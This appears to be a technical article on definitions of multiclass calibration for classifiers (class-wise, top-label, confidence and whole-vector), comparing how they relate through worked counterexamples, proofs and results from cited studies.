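An average over classes can hide large differences in calibration between them. In *Multiclass risk models for ovarian malignancy*, Ledger, Ceusters and colleagues (2023) trained six algorithms on 5,909 patients to tell benign ovarian tumours from four malignant types, which need different treatment. They drew a calibration curve for each type on 3,199 other patients and summarised it by an index that is 0 for a perfect curve and 1 for a flat one. The table below gives their results for two of the algorithms, without the blood marker CA125. The column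 for the other four types is calculated from their figures.

| | Mean of all five types | Secondary metastatic tumours | Mean of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.030 | 0.068 | 0.020 |
| Multinomial logistic regression | 0.056 | 0.013 | 0.067 |

XGBoost had the best mean of the six algorithms, but plain regression was best on secondary metastatic tumours, the rarest type. Regression would be best overall only if this type had more than about 46% of the weight, instead of the 20% it has under equal weighting. Only 172 of the 3,199 patients had this type, so the evidence on it is fairly limited. When the models also used CA125, the two algorithms had similar results on the rare type, at 0.041 for XGBoost and 0.035 for regression.

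The weights $w_k$ affect only how one grades a finished classifier. Developers also use "class weights" during training, to make mistakes on a rare class more costly, and those weights distort the probabilities. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (2022) studies a two-class log-loss with weight $\beta$ on the positive class and $1-\beta$ on the negative one. If the true risk is $q$, the prediction that minimises the expected loss is

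$$\frac{\beta q}{\beta q + (1-\beta)(1-q)}.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$ this equals $q$. A patient whose risk is 10% gets a prediction of 50% with $\beta = 0.9$ and about 92% with $\beta = 0.99$. So someone who wants reliable probabilities for a rare disease should apply the weights in evaluation rather than in training, or correct for the training weights afterwards.

### Using one entry, and using two

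Kumar and colleagues imagine a patient to whom a system gives a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer, and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. If the system is class-wise calibrated, the doctor can trust the 10% as an average over all patients given that probability of aggressive cancer, though their other probabilities may differ widely. The rate may be higher or lower among patients with exactly the same vector of probabilities.

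Rules that use a single entry are safe too. If a hospital orders a scan for everyone whose predicted risk of this cancer is at least 10%, the share of those patients who have the cancer equals their average predicted risk. One minus an entry works just as well. Ledger and colleagues cite a consensus that doctors should refer patients to a cancer centre when the risk of any malignancy is at least 10%. That risk is one minus the probability of a benign tumour, so the rule only needs the benign class to be calibrated. (In their study it wasn't. With CA125, all six algorithms gave benign tumours too high a probability on average, and so understated the risk of malignancy.)

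Class-wise calibration gives no such guarantee for a calculation that combines two entries. Suppose a doctor rules out bronchitis for the patients in the earlier example and wants the chance that the illness is an embolism rather than pneumonia. For the vector (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), the predictions give $0.3/(0.2+0.3) = 60\%$, but the true share is 50 of 70, or 71%. For (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), they give 43%, three times the true share of 10 of 70, or 14%. With four or more classes, even the sum of two entries can be wrong.

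### Why the calibrated numbers may not add up to 1

The one-against-rest reading suggests calibrating each class separately, but the resulting probabilities may not sum to 1. Suppose a classifier gives 100 patients probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for bronchitis, pneumonia and embolism, and 60, 30 and 10 of them have those diseases. It gives another 100 patients (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), and the counts are 40, 20 and 40. Calibrating each class separately replaces each probability with the observed frequency of that disease among all the patients who received that probability for it. The two vectors become (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), which sum to 0.9 and 1.1.

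| Original vector | After calibrating each class | Total |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.9 |
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) | 1.1 |

Each recalibrated probability is correct for its own disease. The 0.7 for bronchitis became 0.5 because 100 of the 200 patients who received it have bronchitis. But that 0.5 is an average over both vectors, while the probabilities for the other two diseases each come from a single vector, so the three probabilities in each recalibrated vector don't sum to 1. Their sums do average to 1 over all the patients, because the average calibrated probability of each class equals its overall frequency, and these frequencies sum to 1.

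Arad and Rosset (2025), in *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques*, state the assumption behind treating the classes separately:

$$P(Y=i \mid f(X)) = P(Y=i \mid f_i(X)).$$

This condition means that once the probability given to class $i$ is known, the other entries add no information about whether the case belongs to class $i$. If it held, calibrating the classes one by one would produce the whole-vector calibration function, and the calibrated probabilities would add up to 1 apart from sampling error. It fails in the example, where a 0.7 for bronchitis goes with a true rate of 60% in one vector and 40% in the other. A total that differs from 1 by more than sampling error is therefore a sign that the entries have to be considered together.

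The usual remedy when the recalibrated probabilities don't sum to 1 is to divide each by their total, but Kull and colleagues point out that the result is not guaranteed to be calibrated. Some researchers leave the probabilities as they are. Arad and Rosset object that this undermines the trust calibration is supposed to create, and their recalibration method requires the probabilities to sum to 1. How much the total matters depends on the use. A doctor who reads only the probability of an embolism is unaffected if the total is 0.9. Scoring a classifier by log-loss does require probabilities that sum to 1, because otherwise a classifier could get a perfect score by giving every class a probability of 1.

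## Confidence calibration and top-label calibration

Many systems use only the predicted class and its probability. A diagnosis app might display "eczema, 80%", and a photo archive might file a picture under "heron" whenever the classifier assigns that class a probability of at least 90%. Their users need this probability to be right and can ignore the rest of the vector. Two definitions of calibration cover it, and they differ in whether they assess each predicted class separately.

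Let $c(X)$ be the predicted class and $h(X)$ its confidence. (If two classes tie for the highest probability, any fixed rule can choose between them.) The classifier has confidence calibration if

$$P(Y=c(X) \mid h(X)) = h(X).$$

A classifier is confidence-calibrated if, for every $q$, it gets a fraction $q$ of the cases with confidence $q$ right, taking all predicted classes together. Silva Filho and colleagues trace this definition to Guo and colleagues.

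Top-label calibration, which Gupta and Ramdas proposed in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, conditions on the predicted class as well:

$$P(Y=c(X) \mid c(X), h(X)) = h(X).$$

For every class $l$ and confidence $q$, a fraction $q$ of the cases that the classifier predicts to be class $l$ with confidence $q$ belong to class $l$.

| Predicted vector | Predicted class | Confidence |
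|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 1 | 0.6 |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | 1 | 0.6 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 2 | 0.6 |

Confidence calibration pools all three rows. Top-label calibration pools the first two and treats the third separately. Unlike class-wise calibration, both ignore the probabilities of classes the classifier did not predict.

With two classes, top-label calibration is the same as the ordinary two-class definition, because the predicted class and the confidence together determine both probabilities. Confidence calibration is weaker, even with two classes. Suppose a classifier gives half of a clinic's patients a disease probability of 0.8, and 70% of them have the disease. It gives the other half a probability of 0.2, and 10% of them have it. The classifier predicts "disease" for the first half and is right 70% of the time. It predicts "no disease" for the second half and is right 90% of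 the time. Its confidence is 0.8 for every patient and it is right for 80% of them, so it is confidence-calibrated, although both disease probabilities are too high by 0.1.

### Conflicting names

Two years before Gupta and Ramdas, Kumar and colleagues had defined a "top-label calibration error":

$$\left( E\Bigl[\bigl(P(Y=c(X) \mid h(X)) - h(X)\bigr)^2\Bigr] \right)^{1/2}.$$

This conditions on the confidence alone, so it measures confidence calibration. Gupta and Ramdas point out the clash and call the older kind of error conf-ECE, a name they take from Kull and colleagues. Most papers call it ECE.

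Papers still use "top-label" in conflicting ways. *Optimizing Estimators of Squared Calibration Errors in Classification* (2024) defines "top-label confidence calibrated" by conditioning on the highest probability alone, and *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) heads a table of ECE values "top-label calibration", whereas *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) uses "top-label" as Gupta and Ramdas do. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025), in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, avoid the ambiguity by calling the confidence version "top-class calibration error". They abbreviate it to TCE, which is also Kumar and colleagues' abbreviation for their own measure, but they average absolute gaps instead of squared ones.

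Verbal definitions can also mislead. Silva Filho and colleagues define confidence calibration using instances "being predicted this class with confidence α", which sounds like top-label calibration. The formula is the safest guide. If the predicted class does not appear to the right of the conditioning bar, the paper is about confidence calibration.

### Two patients with the same confidence

To show how much the definitions can differ, Gupta and Ramdas imagine two equally common types of patient. The classifier predicts a different disease for each type, with the same confidence in both cases. Here is their example with 1,000 patients of each type.

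| Patient type | Predicted disease | Confidence | Patients who have that disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Disease 1 | 0.6 | 200 of 1,000 |
| b | Disease 2 | 0.6 | 1,000 of 1,000 |

The classifier is right for 1,200 of the 2,000 patients, or 60%, which matches its stated confidence of 0.6, so it has confidence calibration. But 0.6 is the wrong probability for both types of patient, because 20% of type a patients and all type b patients have the disease predicted for them.

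The two calibration errors, with absolute gaps, are

$$\text{confidence error} = E\,\bigl|P(Y=c(X) \mid h(X)) - h(X)\bigr|,$$

$$\text{top-label error} = E\,\bigl|P(Y=c(X) \mid c(X), h(X)) - h(X)\bigr|.$$

In the example, the confidence error is $|0.6 - 0.6| = 0$. The top-label error is $0.5 \times |0.2 - 0.6| + 0.5 \times |1.0 - 0.6| = 0.4$.

A patient who hears "disease 1, 60%" wants to know what fraction of the people who heard the same thing have disease 1. Confidence calibration instead considers everyone who heard "60%" about any disease, and measures what fraction have the disease they heard about. Gupta and Ramdas argue that one should condition on everything the recipient learns, which in practice always includes the predicted class along with the confidence.

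The argument singles out top-label calibration only when the system reports one class and one number. A patient who sees all the probabilities could use the same reasoning to demand whole-vector calibration.

### Why the top-label error is never smaller

In the example, errors for the two diseases cancelled when confidence calibration pooled them. Pooling can reduce the measured error in this way but cannot increase it, so the confidence error never exceeds the top-label error. Gupta and Ramdas prove this with Jensen's inequality.

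Let $G$ be the gap for a given predicted class and confidence:

$$G = P(Y=c(X) \mid c(X), h(X)) - h(X).$$

For patients of type a it is $-0.4$, and for type b it is $+0.4$. Averaging $G$ over all the predictions with the same confidence gives the gap in the confidence error:

$$P(Y=c(X) \mid h(X)) - h(X) = E[G \mid h(X)].$$

Jensen's inequality, applied to the absolute value, says that the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values:

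$$\bigl|E[G \mid h(X)]\bigr| \le E\bigl[\,|G| \;\big|\; h(X)\bigr].$$

Averaging both sides over all confidences gives the confidence error on the left and the top-label error on the right. The same reasoning works for squared gaps.

The two errors differ exactly when, at some confidence, overconfidence on some predicted classes at least partly cancels underconfidence on others. A classifier that is overconfident whichever class it predicts therefore has the same error under both definitions.

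Even when errors for different classes don't cancel, their average can hide large differences between classes. Gupta and Ramdas trained a random forest to predict which of seven forest types covers a piece of land. Its errors ran in the same direction for all seven predicted classes, though the paper calls the model underconfident in one place and overconfident in another. The top-label error was much higher for the three rarest types than for the others, which a single average over all predictions would not show.

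### A ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10

Gupta and Ramdas reported a real case of cancellation in 2021, using a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. They sorted the 10,000 test images by confidence into ten equal-width bins. In the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, the average confidence was 0.545 and the overall accuracy was almost the same. But within that bin, the network was right only about 20% of the time when it predicted class 1 and about 90% of the time when it predicted class 8.

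These two figures probably rest on very few images. Nearly 92% of the test images were in the top bin and none were in the bottom one. The other eight bins held about 800 images in total, or roughly ten per bin for each predicted class. If the true accuracy for a class were 0.545, a sample of ten images would have an accuracy of 20% or less about 3% of the time. Across ten classes, the chance of at least one such result is about a quarter. In the paper's appendix, the gap for class 1 in this bin is roughly 0.15, which does not fit an accuracy of 0.2.

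The top bin provides better evidence. Its overall gap was about 0.01, but the gap was about 0.05 when the network predicted class 4. That class accounted for roughly 8% of the test images, or 800, enough that chance would typically produce a deviation of only about 0.01.

Across four network designs and 5 to 25 bins, the estimated top-label error was often two to three times the confidence error. Some of this difference is also noise, because dividing each bin among ten predicted classes leaves about a tenth as many images in each group, which makes the random errors about $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times as large. Taking absolute values then prevents these errors from cancelling, so a perfectly calibrated network would show a similar ratio by chance.

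The size of the top-label error is more informative than its ratio to the confidence error. With 15 bins, the ResNet-50's estimated top-label error was 0.025, while a rough calculation suggests that noise alone would produce about 0.01. The network therefore seems to have some top-label miscalibration, but the experiment does not establish that its true top-label error is two or three times its confidence error.

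### When confidence calibration is enough

Confidence calibration is enough for someone who only needs to know how often the classifier is wrong overall. Guo and colleagues suggest that an automated diagnosis system should hand a case to a human doctor when its confidence is low. Suppose a hospital accepts the predicted diagnosis whenever the confidence is at least $t$ and sends the other cases to a doctor. If the classifier has confidence calibration, the error rate among the accepted cases is

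$$P(Y \ne c(X) \mid h(X) \ge t) = 1 - E[h(X) \mid h(X) \ge t].$$

If the accepted cases have an average confidence of 0.96, 4% of the accepted diagnoses are wrong. The hospital can therefore compare thresholds on new patients before it knows their true diagnoses, as long as they come from the same population. Top-label calibration would not improve the estimate of the total.

*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* lists three uses that need only one confidence value: rejecting uncertain predictions, spotting inputs unlike the training data, and choosing which cases people should label next. It calls stronger definitions of calibration "both difficult and useless" for these uses.

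Confidence calibration has some use for rejecting uncertain predictions because it makes the error rate predictable, but it doesn't ensure that the cases most likely to be misdiagnosed go to a doctor. In the example with two types of patient, a threshold of 0.6 accepts everyone, and 40% of the diagnoses are wrong, as the confidence implies. If the classifier instead gave the true rates, 0.2 for type a and 1.0 for type b, the same threshold would send every patient of type a to a doctor and accept only type b, with no errors.

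*JUCAL* (2026) describes an extreme version of this problem, similar to the constant base-rate forecast. Keeping the predicted classes but replacing every confidence with the classifier's overall accuracy brings the confidence error to zero, but then no threshold can separate the doubtful cases. The top-label error also falls to zero if one instead replaces each confidence with the accuracy for its predicted class.

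### When the predicted class matters

Top-label calibration is the better choice when the predicted class determines what happens next. Gupta and Ramdas describe a model that gives a patient a 95% chance of grade III cancer, which leads the doctor to recommend an invasive treatment. The doctor would like to know how many patients with this recommendation do not have grade III cancer. Top-label calibration implies that 5% of patients with a 95% prediction of grade III do not have it. Confidence calibration implies only that 5% of all predictions made with 95% confidence are wrong, whichever grade they predict.

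Gupta and Ramdas accept that confidence calibration is most useful when accuracy is high. How far high accuracy protects the patients with one predicted class depends on how common that prediction is. At confidence $q$, a fraction $1-q$ of the predictions are wrong. If a class makes up a share $s$ of these predictions, then even if all the errors fall on that class, its error rate is at most

$$\frac{1-q}{s}.$$

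At 95% confidence, a grade that makes up half of the predictions can have an error rate of up to 10%, twice what the patients would expect. The limit rises to 50% for a grade that makes up a tenth of the predictions and to 100% for one that makes up a twentieth, so every prediction of that last grade could be wrong while the classifier was still confidence-calibrated. The guarantee is therefore weakest for rarely predicted classes, which in medicine may be the serious diseases.

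The harm an error causes also matters. If treating a healthy patient for one disease is far more harmful than treating them for another, a hospital needs to know which predictions are wrong as well as how many.

### How much data each definition needs

The main practical argument for confidence calibration is that checking it takes less data. *Optimizing Estimators of Squared Calibration Errors in Classification* notes that confidence calibration conditions on a single number, however many classes there are. Top-label calibration requires the same check for each predicted class.

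*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* uses ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, as an example. The test set has 25,000 images, 25 for each class, so an accurate classifier predicts each class about 25 times. With the usual 15 bins, each predicted class has fewer than two images per bin on average, far too few to estimate an accuracy. Confidence calibration pools the classes, which gives about 1,700 images per bin on average, though most are in the highest-confidence bins.

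Gupta and Ramdas ran into this problem in their experiments on CIFAR-100. They had 5,000 images for recalibration, and the network predicted one class only 31 times. Their method, which recalibrates each predicted class separately, raised the ResNet-50's estimated top-label error from 0.118 to 0.143. They expect it to be competitive when there are at least 200 held-out cases per class, which would mean 20,000 for CIFAR-100 and 200,000 for ImageNet.

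The requirement is easier to meet for a user who cares about only a few classes. The top-label condition applies separately to each predicted class, so a hospital concerned mainly with one disease can collect cases where the classifier predicts that disease and check calibration on those cases alone.

### Top-K versions

Both definitions assume that users act only on the predicted class. Hegazy and colleagues criticise such definitions for assuming how people will use the predictions. For example, a doctor who orders tests for the two most likely diseases also relies on the second-highest probability.

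Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines*, extended confidence calibration to lower-ranked predictions. (This Gupta is Kartik Gupta, while the co-author of Ramdas is Chirag Gupta.) Let $c^{(r)}(X)$ be the class with the $r$-th highest probability, and let $h^{(r)}(X)$ be that probability. The classifier is calibrated at rank $r$ if

$$P(Y=c^{(r)}(X) \mid h^{(r)}(X)) = h^{(r)}(X).$$

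When this holds for every rank from 1 to some chosen number, Gupta and Ramdas call it top-K-confidence calibration. The K in this name is the number of ranks, not the number of classes. Their top-K-label calibration adds the class at each rank to the condition:

$$P(Y=c^{(r)}(X) \mid c^{(r)}(X), h^{(r)}(X)) = h^{(r)}(X).$$

When K = 1, top-K-confidence and top-K-label calibration are the original confidence and top-label definitions. When K = 3, top-K-label calibration would require, for example, that 30% of patients have pneumonia among those for whom the classifier ranks it second with a probability of 30%.

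Gupta and colleagues also define calibration for a shortlist. Add up the $r$ highest probabilities, $S_r(X) = h^{(1)}(X) + \dots + h^{(r)}(X)$. The classifier is calibrated "within the top $r$" if

$$P\bigl(Y \in \{c^{(1)}(X), \dots, c^{(r)}(X)\} \mid S_r(X)\bigr) = S_r(X).$$

If the top two probabilities add up to 0.9, the true class should be one of those two in 90% of such cases.

Calibration at each rank does not guarantee a calibrated shortlist. Suppose a classifier outputs three vectors, each for 100 patients, with the diseases listed from most to least likely.

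| Predicted vector | Has the first disease | Has the second | Has the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 60 | 20 | 20 |

The first two ranks are each calibrated. A top probability of 0.5 is right for 100 of 200 patients, and one of 0.6 for 60 of 100. A second probability of 0.3 is right for 60 of 200, and one of 0.4 for 40 of 100. But the top two probabilities in the first vector sum to 0.8, and all 100 of those patients have one of the two diseases. In the other two vectors they sum to 0.9, and only 160 of the 200 patients have one of the two diseases. A doctor who tested only for the two most likely diseases would expect to miss 10% of the diagnoses in this second group but would miss 20%.

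## Which definitions imply which

Whole-vector calibration implies the other three kinds, and top-label calibration implies confidence calibration. With three or more classes there are no other implications.

| A classifier with | is whole-vector calibrated | is class-wise calibrated | is top-label calibrated | is confidence-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-vector calibration | yes | always | always | always |
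| Class-wise calibration | not always | yes | not always | not always |
| Top-label calibration | not always | not always | yes | always |
| Confidence calibration | not always | not always | not always | yes |

*Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) lists the same implications and uses counterexamples to rule out all the others. It calls top-label calibration "class-wise confidence calibration", which is easy to confuse with class-wise calibration.

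### Proofs by averaging

All four implications use the same fact about pooling groups of cases. If a fraction $q$ of the cases in each group belong to a class, then a fraction $q$ of the pooled cases do too.

Take the cases that received probability $q$ for class $l$. They may have many different vectors, but every one of those vectors has $q$ in position $l$. If the classifier has whole-vector calibration, a fraction $q$ of the cases with each vector belong to class $l$, so the same is true of all these cases together. In symbols,

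$$P(Y=l \mid f_l(X)) = E\bigl[P(Y=l \mid f(X)) \mid f_l(X)\bigr] = E[f_l(X) \mid f_l(X)] = f_l(X).$$

This is class-wise calibration, and *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* proves it in the same way.

The vector also determines the predicted class $c$ and its confidence $h$, so the same steps lead from whole-vector to top-label calibration:

$$P(Y=c \mid c, h) = E\bigl[P(Y=c \mid f(X)) \mid c, h\bigr] = E[h \mid c, h] = h.$$

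Pooling the predicted classes then leads from top-label to confidence calibration:

$$P(Y=c \mid h) = E\bigl[P(Y=c \mid c, h) \mid h\bigr] = E[h \mid h] = h.$$

Together, the last two results show that whole-vector calibration implies confidence calibration.

Neither class-wise nor top-label calibration follows from the other by averaging. Among the cases where a classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.4, some have class 1 as the predicted class, and the others have another class with a higher probability. Class-wise calibration requires class 1 to occur in 40% of all these cases, but the frequency can differ between the two groups. Top-label calibration requires a frequency of 40% only in the first group.

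With two classes, whole-vector, class-wise and top-label calibration all reduce to the ordinary two-class definition. Confidence calibration is still strictly weaker, as Resin et al. note and as in the two-class clinic example in the previous section, although Vaicenavicius et al. and Silva Filho et al. call it equivalent too.

Gopalan and colleagues write all four definitions as a single condition, which makes the implications easy to see. Let $Y_k$ be 1 if the case belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and let $w$ be a function that turns the predicted vector into one weight per class. The condition is

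$$E\Bigl[\sum_{k=1}^K w_k(f(X))\,\bigl(Y_k - f_k(X)\bigr)\Bigr] = 0,$$

and the definitions differ only in the weight functions for which it has to hold.

| Definition | Weight functions |
|---|---|
| Whole-vector | All of them |
| Class-wise | Nonzero for one fixed class $l$, and dependent only on $f_l(X)$ |
| Top-label | Nonzero only for the predicted class, and dependent only on that class and its confidence |
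| Confidence | Nonzero only for the predicted class, and dependent only on its confidence |

The weight function that is 1 on class 2 when that class's predicted probability is 0.3, and 0 otherwise, gives the class-wise calibration condition for class 2 at 0.3. One definition implies another if its family of weight functions contains the other's. The top-label family contains every weight function for confidence calibration. The class-wise and top-label families overlap, but neither contains the other.

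### Top-label calibration without class-wise calibration

Suppose a classifier gives every case the vector (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the true class frequencies are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). It always predicts class 1 with confidence 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, so it has top-label calibration and therefore confidence calibration. It does not have class-wise calibration, because class 2 gets a probability of 0.3 and occurs 10% of the time.

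This example also shows that confidence calibration does not imply class-wise calibration. The two types of patient in the previous section showed that it does not imply top-label calibration either.

Top-label calibration does not guarantee that the predicted class is the most common one. In an example by Resin and colleagues, a classifier always predicts (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and the true frequencies are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The confidence of 0.4 in class 1 is correct, but always guessing class 2 would be right more often. This cannot happen at a confidence above one half, because a class that occurs more than half the time is the most common.

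### Class-wise calibration without confidence calibration

The next classifier outputs three vectors, each for a third of the cases.

| Predicted vector | True frequencies | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4, 0.0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Three of the probabilities occur in two vectors each, and the frequencies average out correctly:

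- Class 1 at 0.4: $(0.5 + 0.3)/2 = 0.4$.
- Class 2 at 0.3: $(0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3$.
- Class 3 at 0.1: $(0.2 + 0.0)/2 = 0.1$.

Each of the other three predicted probabilities (0.6 for class 1, 0.5 for class 2 and 0.3 for class 3) occurs in only one vector and equals the frequency of its class given that vector. The classifier therefore has class-wise calibration. But when its confidence is 0.4, its accuracy is 0.5, so it has neither confidence nor top-label calibration.

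The 0.4 for class 1 is too low in the first vector, where class 1 is the predicted class, and too high in the second, where it is the runner-up. These errors cancel in the class-wise check but not in the confidence check, which ignores the runner-up. The bronchitis classifier from the section on class-wise calibration has the same fault. It predicted pneumonia with a confidence of 0.4 for 100 patients, and 60 of them had it.

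Such examples are easy to construct. Once one has chosen the predicted vectors and how often each occurs, class-wise calibration is a set of linear equations in the true frequencies, and Resin and colleagues provide code that uses such equations to build examples. For the three vectors above, all the solutions have the form

$$(0.4+t,\; 0.3-t,\; 0.3), \quad (0.4-t,\; 0.5,\; 0.1+t), \quad (0.6,\; 0.3+t,\; 0.1-t),$$

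with $t$ between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. The table has $t = 0.1$, and only $t = 0$ gives whole-vector calibration. The accuracy at confidence 0.4 is $0.4 + t$, so it can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5 without violating class-wise calibration. At $t = -0.1$, the first vector's true frequencies are (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), and the predicted class is no longer the most common one.

Class-wise calibration does not even ensure that the average confidence equals the overall accuracy. In the table, the average confidence is 0.50 and the accuracy is about 0.53, so the classifier is underconfident overall despite being class-wise calibrated. If $t$ were negative, it would be overconfident.

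Silva Filho and colleagues give a similar counterexample in a footnote, with 40 cases in four groups of ten. The classifier is class-wise calibrated and is right for 12 of the 20 cases with confidence 0.6, as it should be. But it is right for only 7 of the 20 cases with confidence 0.4, or 35%. They say this happens "in rare cases" but do not estimate how rare.

Checking confidence calibration as well as class-wise calibration still does not establish top-label calibration. Here is a classifier with four equally common vectors.

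| Predicted vector | True frequencies | Predicted class | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the predicted probability is 0.4, the average frequency is $(0.5+0.3)/2 = 0.4$ for class 1 and $(0.3+0.5)/2 = 0.4$ for class 2. For class 3, the average frequency is $(0.2+0.4)/2 = 0.3$ when the predicted probability is 0.3, and $(0.2+0.0)/2 = 0.1$ when it is 0.1. The remaining predicted probabilities occur once each and match the true frequencies, so the classifier has class-wise calibration. It also has confidence calibration, because its accuracy at confidence 0.4 is $(0.5+0.3)/2 = 0.4$. But it does not have top-label calibration, because its accuracy is 0.5 when it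 predicts class 1 with confidence 0.4.

### Probabilities above one half

The faulty confidences in these examples are all below one half, and for class-wise calibrated classifiers this is no accident. If class $l$ has a probability $q$ above one half, the other classes share less than one half, so $l$ must be the predicted class and $q$ its confidence. For $q > 1/2$, the two events

$$\{f_l(X) = q\} \quad \text{and} \quad \{c(X) = l,\; h(X) = q\}$$

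are therefore the same, and so are the class-wise claim and the top-label claim about them:

$$P(Y=l \mid f_l(X)=q) = P(Y=l \mid c(X)=l,\; h(X)=q).$$

If a classifier is class-wise calibrated, its confidences above one half are correct for every predicted class. Conversely, if it is top-label calibrated, every class probability above one half is correct. Both implications hold because a class with probability above one half must be the predicted class. This argument fails at exactly one half, because two classes can tie. In the vector (0.5, 0.5, 0), the first two classes both have probability one half, but only one is the predicted class.

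All of the top-label error of a class-wise calibrated classifier comes from cases with a confidence of one half or less. No gap between confidence and accuracy can exceed 1, so if 3% of cases have such a low confidence, the top-label error and the confidence error are both below 0.03. Serious disagreement between the definitions can therefore reasonably be called rare for an accurate classifier that is usually confident. This bound is of little use on a hard problem with many classes, where most confidences may be below one half.

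Real classifiers are never perfectly calibrated, but the same argument connects the sizes of the errors. Writing $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ for a factor that is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise,

$$\sum_{l=1}^K E\Bigl[\bigl|P(Y=l \mid f_l) - f_l\bigr|\,\mathbf{1}\{f_l > \tfrac12\}\Bigr] = E\Bigl[\bigl|P(Y=c \mid c, h) - h\bigr|\,\mathbf{1}\{h > \tfrac12\}\Bigr].$$

The right-hand side is the part of the top-label error that comes from confidences above one half. It is at most the sum of the class-wise errors over all $K$ classes, which is $K$ times their average. Papers usually report the average, which can look misleadingly small when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, Gupta and Ramdas estimated an average class-wise error of 0.0022 for their ResNet-50, compared with a top-label error of 0.118. These figures are consistent, even though the second is more than 50 times the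 first, because the class-wise errors add up to 0.22 over the 100 classes.

### Three kinds of calibration without the fourth

A classifier can have class-wise, top-label and confidence calibration even when every probability vector it predicts differs from the true class frequencies among the inputs given that vector. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give an example with six equally common predictions.

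| Predicted vector | True frequencies | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 3 |
| (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | (0.0, 0.7, 0.3) | 2 |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 3 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 2 |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.0, 0.3) | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 1 |

Each class receives each of the probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in two of the vectors. This makes nine class-wise claims, all of which are true.

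| Probability | Frequency of class 1 | Frequency of class 2 | Frequency of class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.2 + 0.0)/2 = 0.1 | (0.2 + 0.0)/2 = 0.1 | (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1 |
| 0.3 | (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3 | (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3 | (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3 |
| 0.6 | (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6 | (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6 | (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6 |

The confidence is always 0.6, and the overall accuracy is

$$\frac{0.6 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.5}{6} = 0.6,$$

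so the classifier has confidence calibration. Vaicenavicius and colleagues stop there, since their paper predates top-label calibration, but the example has that property too. Because 0.6 is above one half, the bottom row of the second table is also the top-label check: whichever class the classifier predicts, it is right 60% of the time.

Yet no predicted vector equals its true frequencies. Each one is off by 0.1 on two classes, so the whole-vector calibration error is 0.2 in L1, while the other three errors are zero. Even with unlimited data, checks of those three kinds would miss this error. The error matters to anyone who compares two probabilities from the same vector. For instance, the last vector makes class 1 twice as likely as class 2, but the true ratio is 5 to 4.

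### The usual ranking

Introductions to the subject often rank the definitions in a single order of strength. Valdenegro-Toro's University of Groningen lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), still give the order as "Confidence < Classwise < Multiclass", where "multiclass" means whole-vector calibration. Silva Filho and colleagues likewise call the three definitions "increasingly stronger" when there are more than two classes, although they give an exception in a footnote.

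Whole-vector calibration implies both class-wise and top-label calibration, neither of which implies the other. Top-label calibration in turn implies confidence calibration. Neither class-wise nor confidence calibration is stronger than the other, because a classifier can have either one alone.

Lane justifies the usual ranking by calling class-wise calibration "more restrictive" than confidence calibration, because overestimates for one class cannot cancel underestimates for another. That is true, but class-wise calibration still lets errors for a single class cancel between cases where that class is predicted and cases where it has the same probability but another class is predicted. Confidence calibration never pools those cases.

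*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) explains that definitions such as confidence and class-wise calibration are weaker than whole-vector calibration because they reduce the vector to fewer dimensions and lose information. This argument does not rank confidence and class-wise calibration against each other, since they discard different information.

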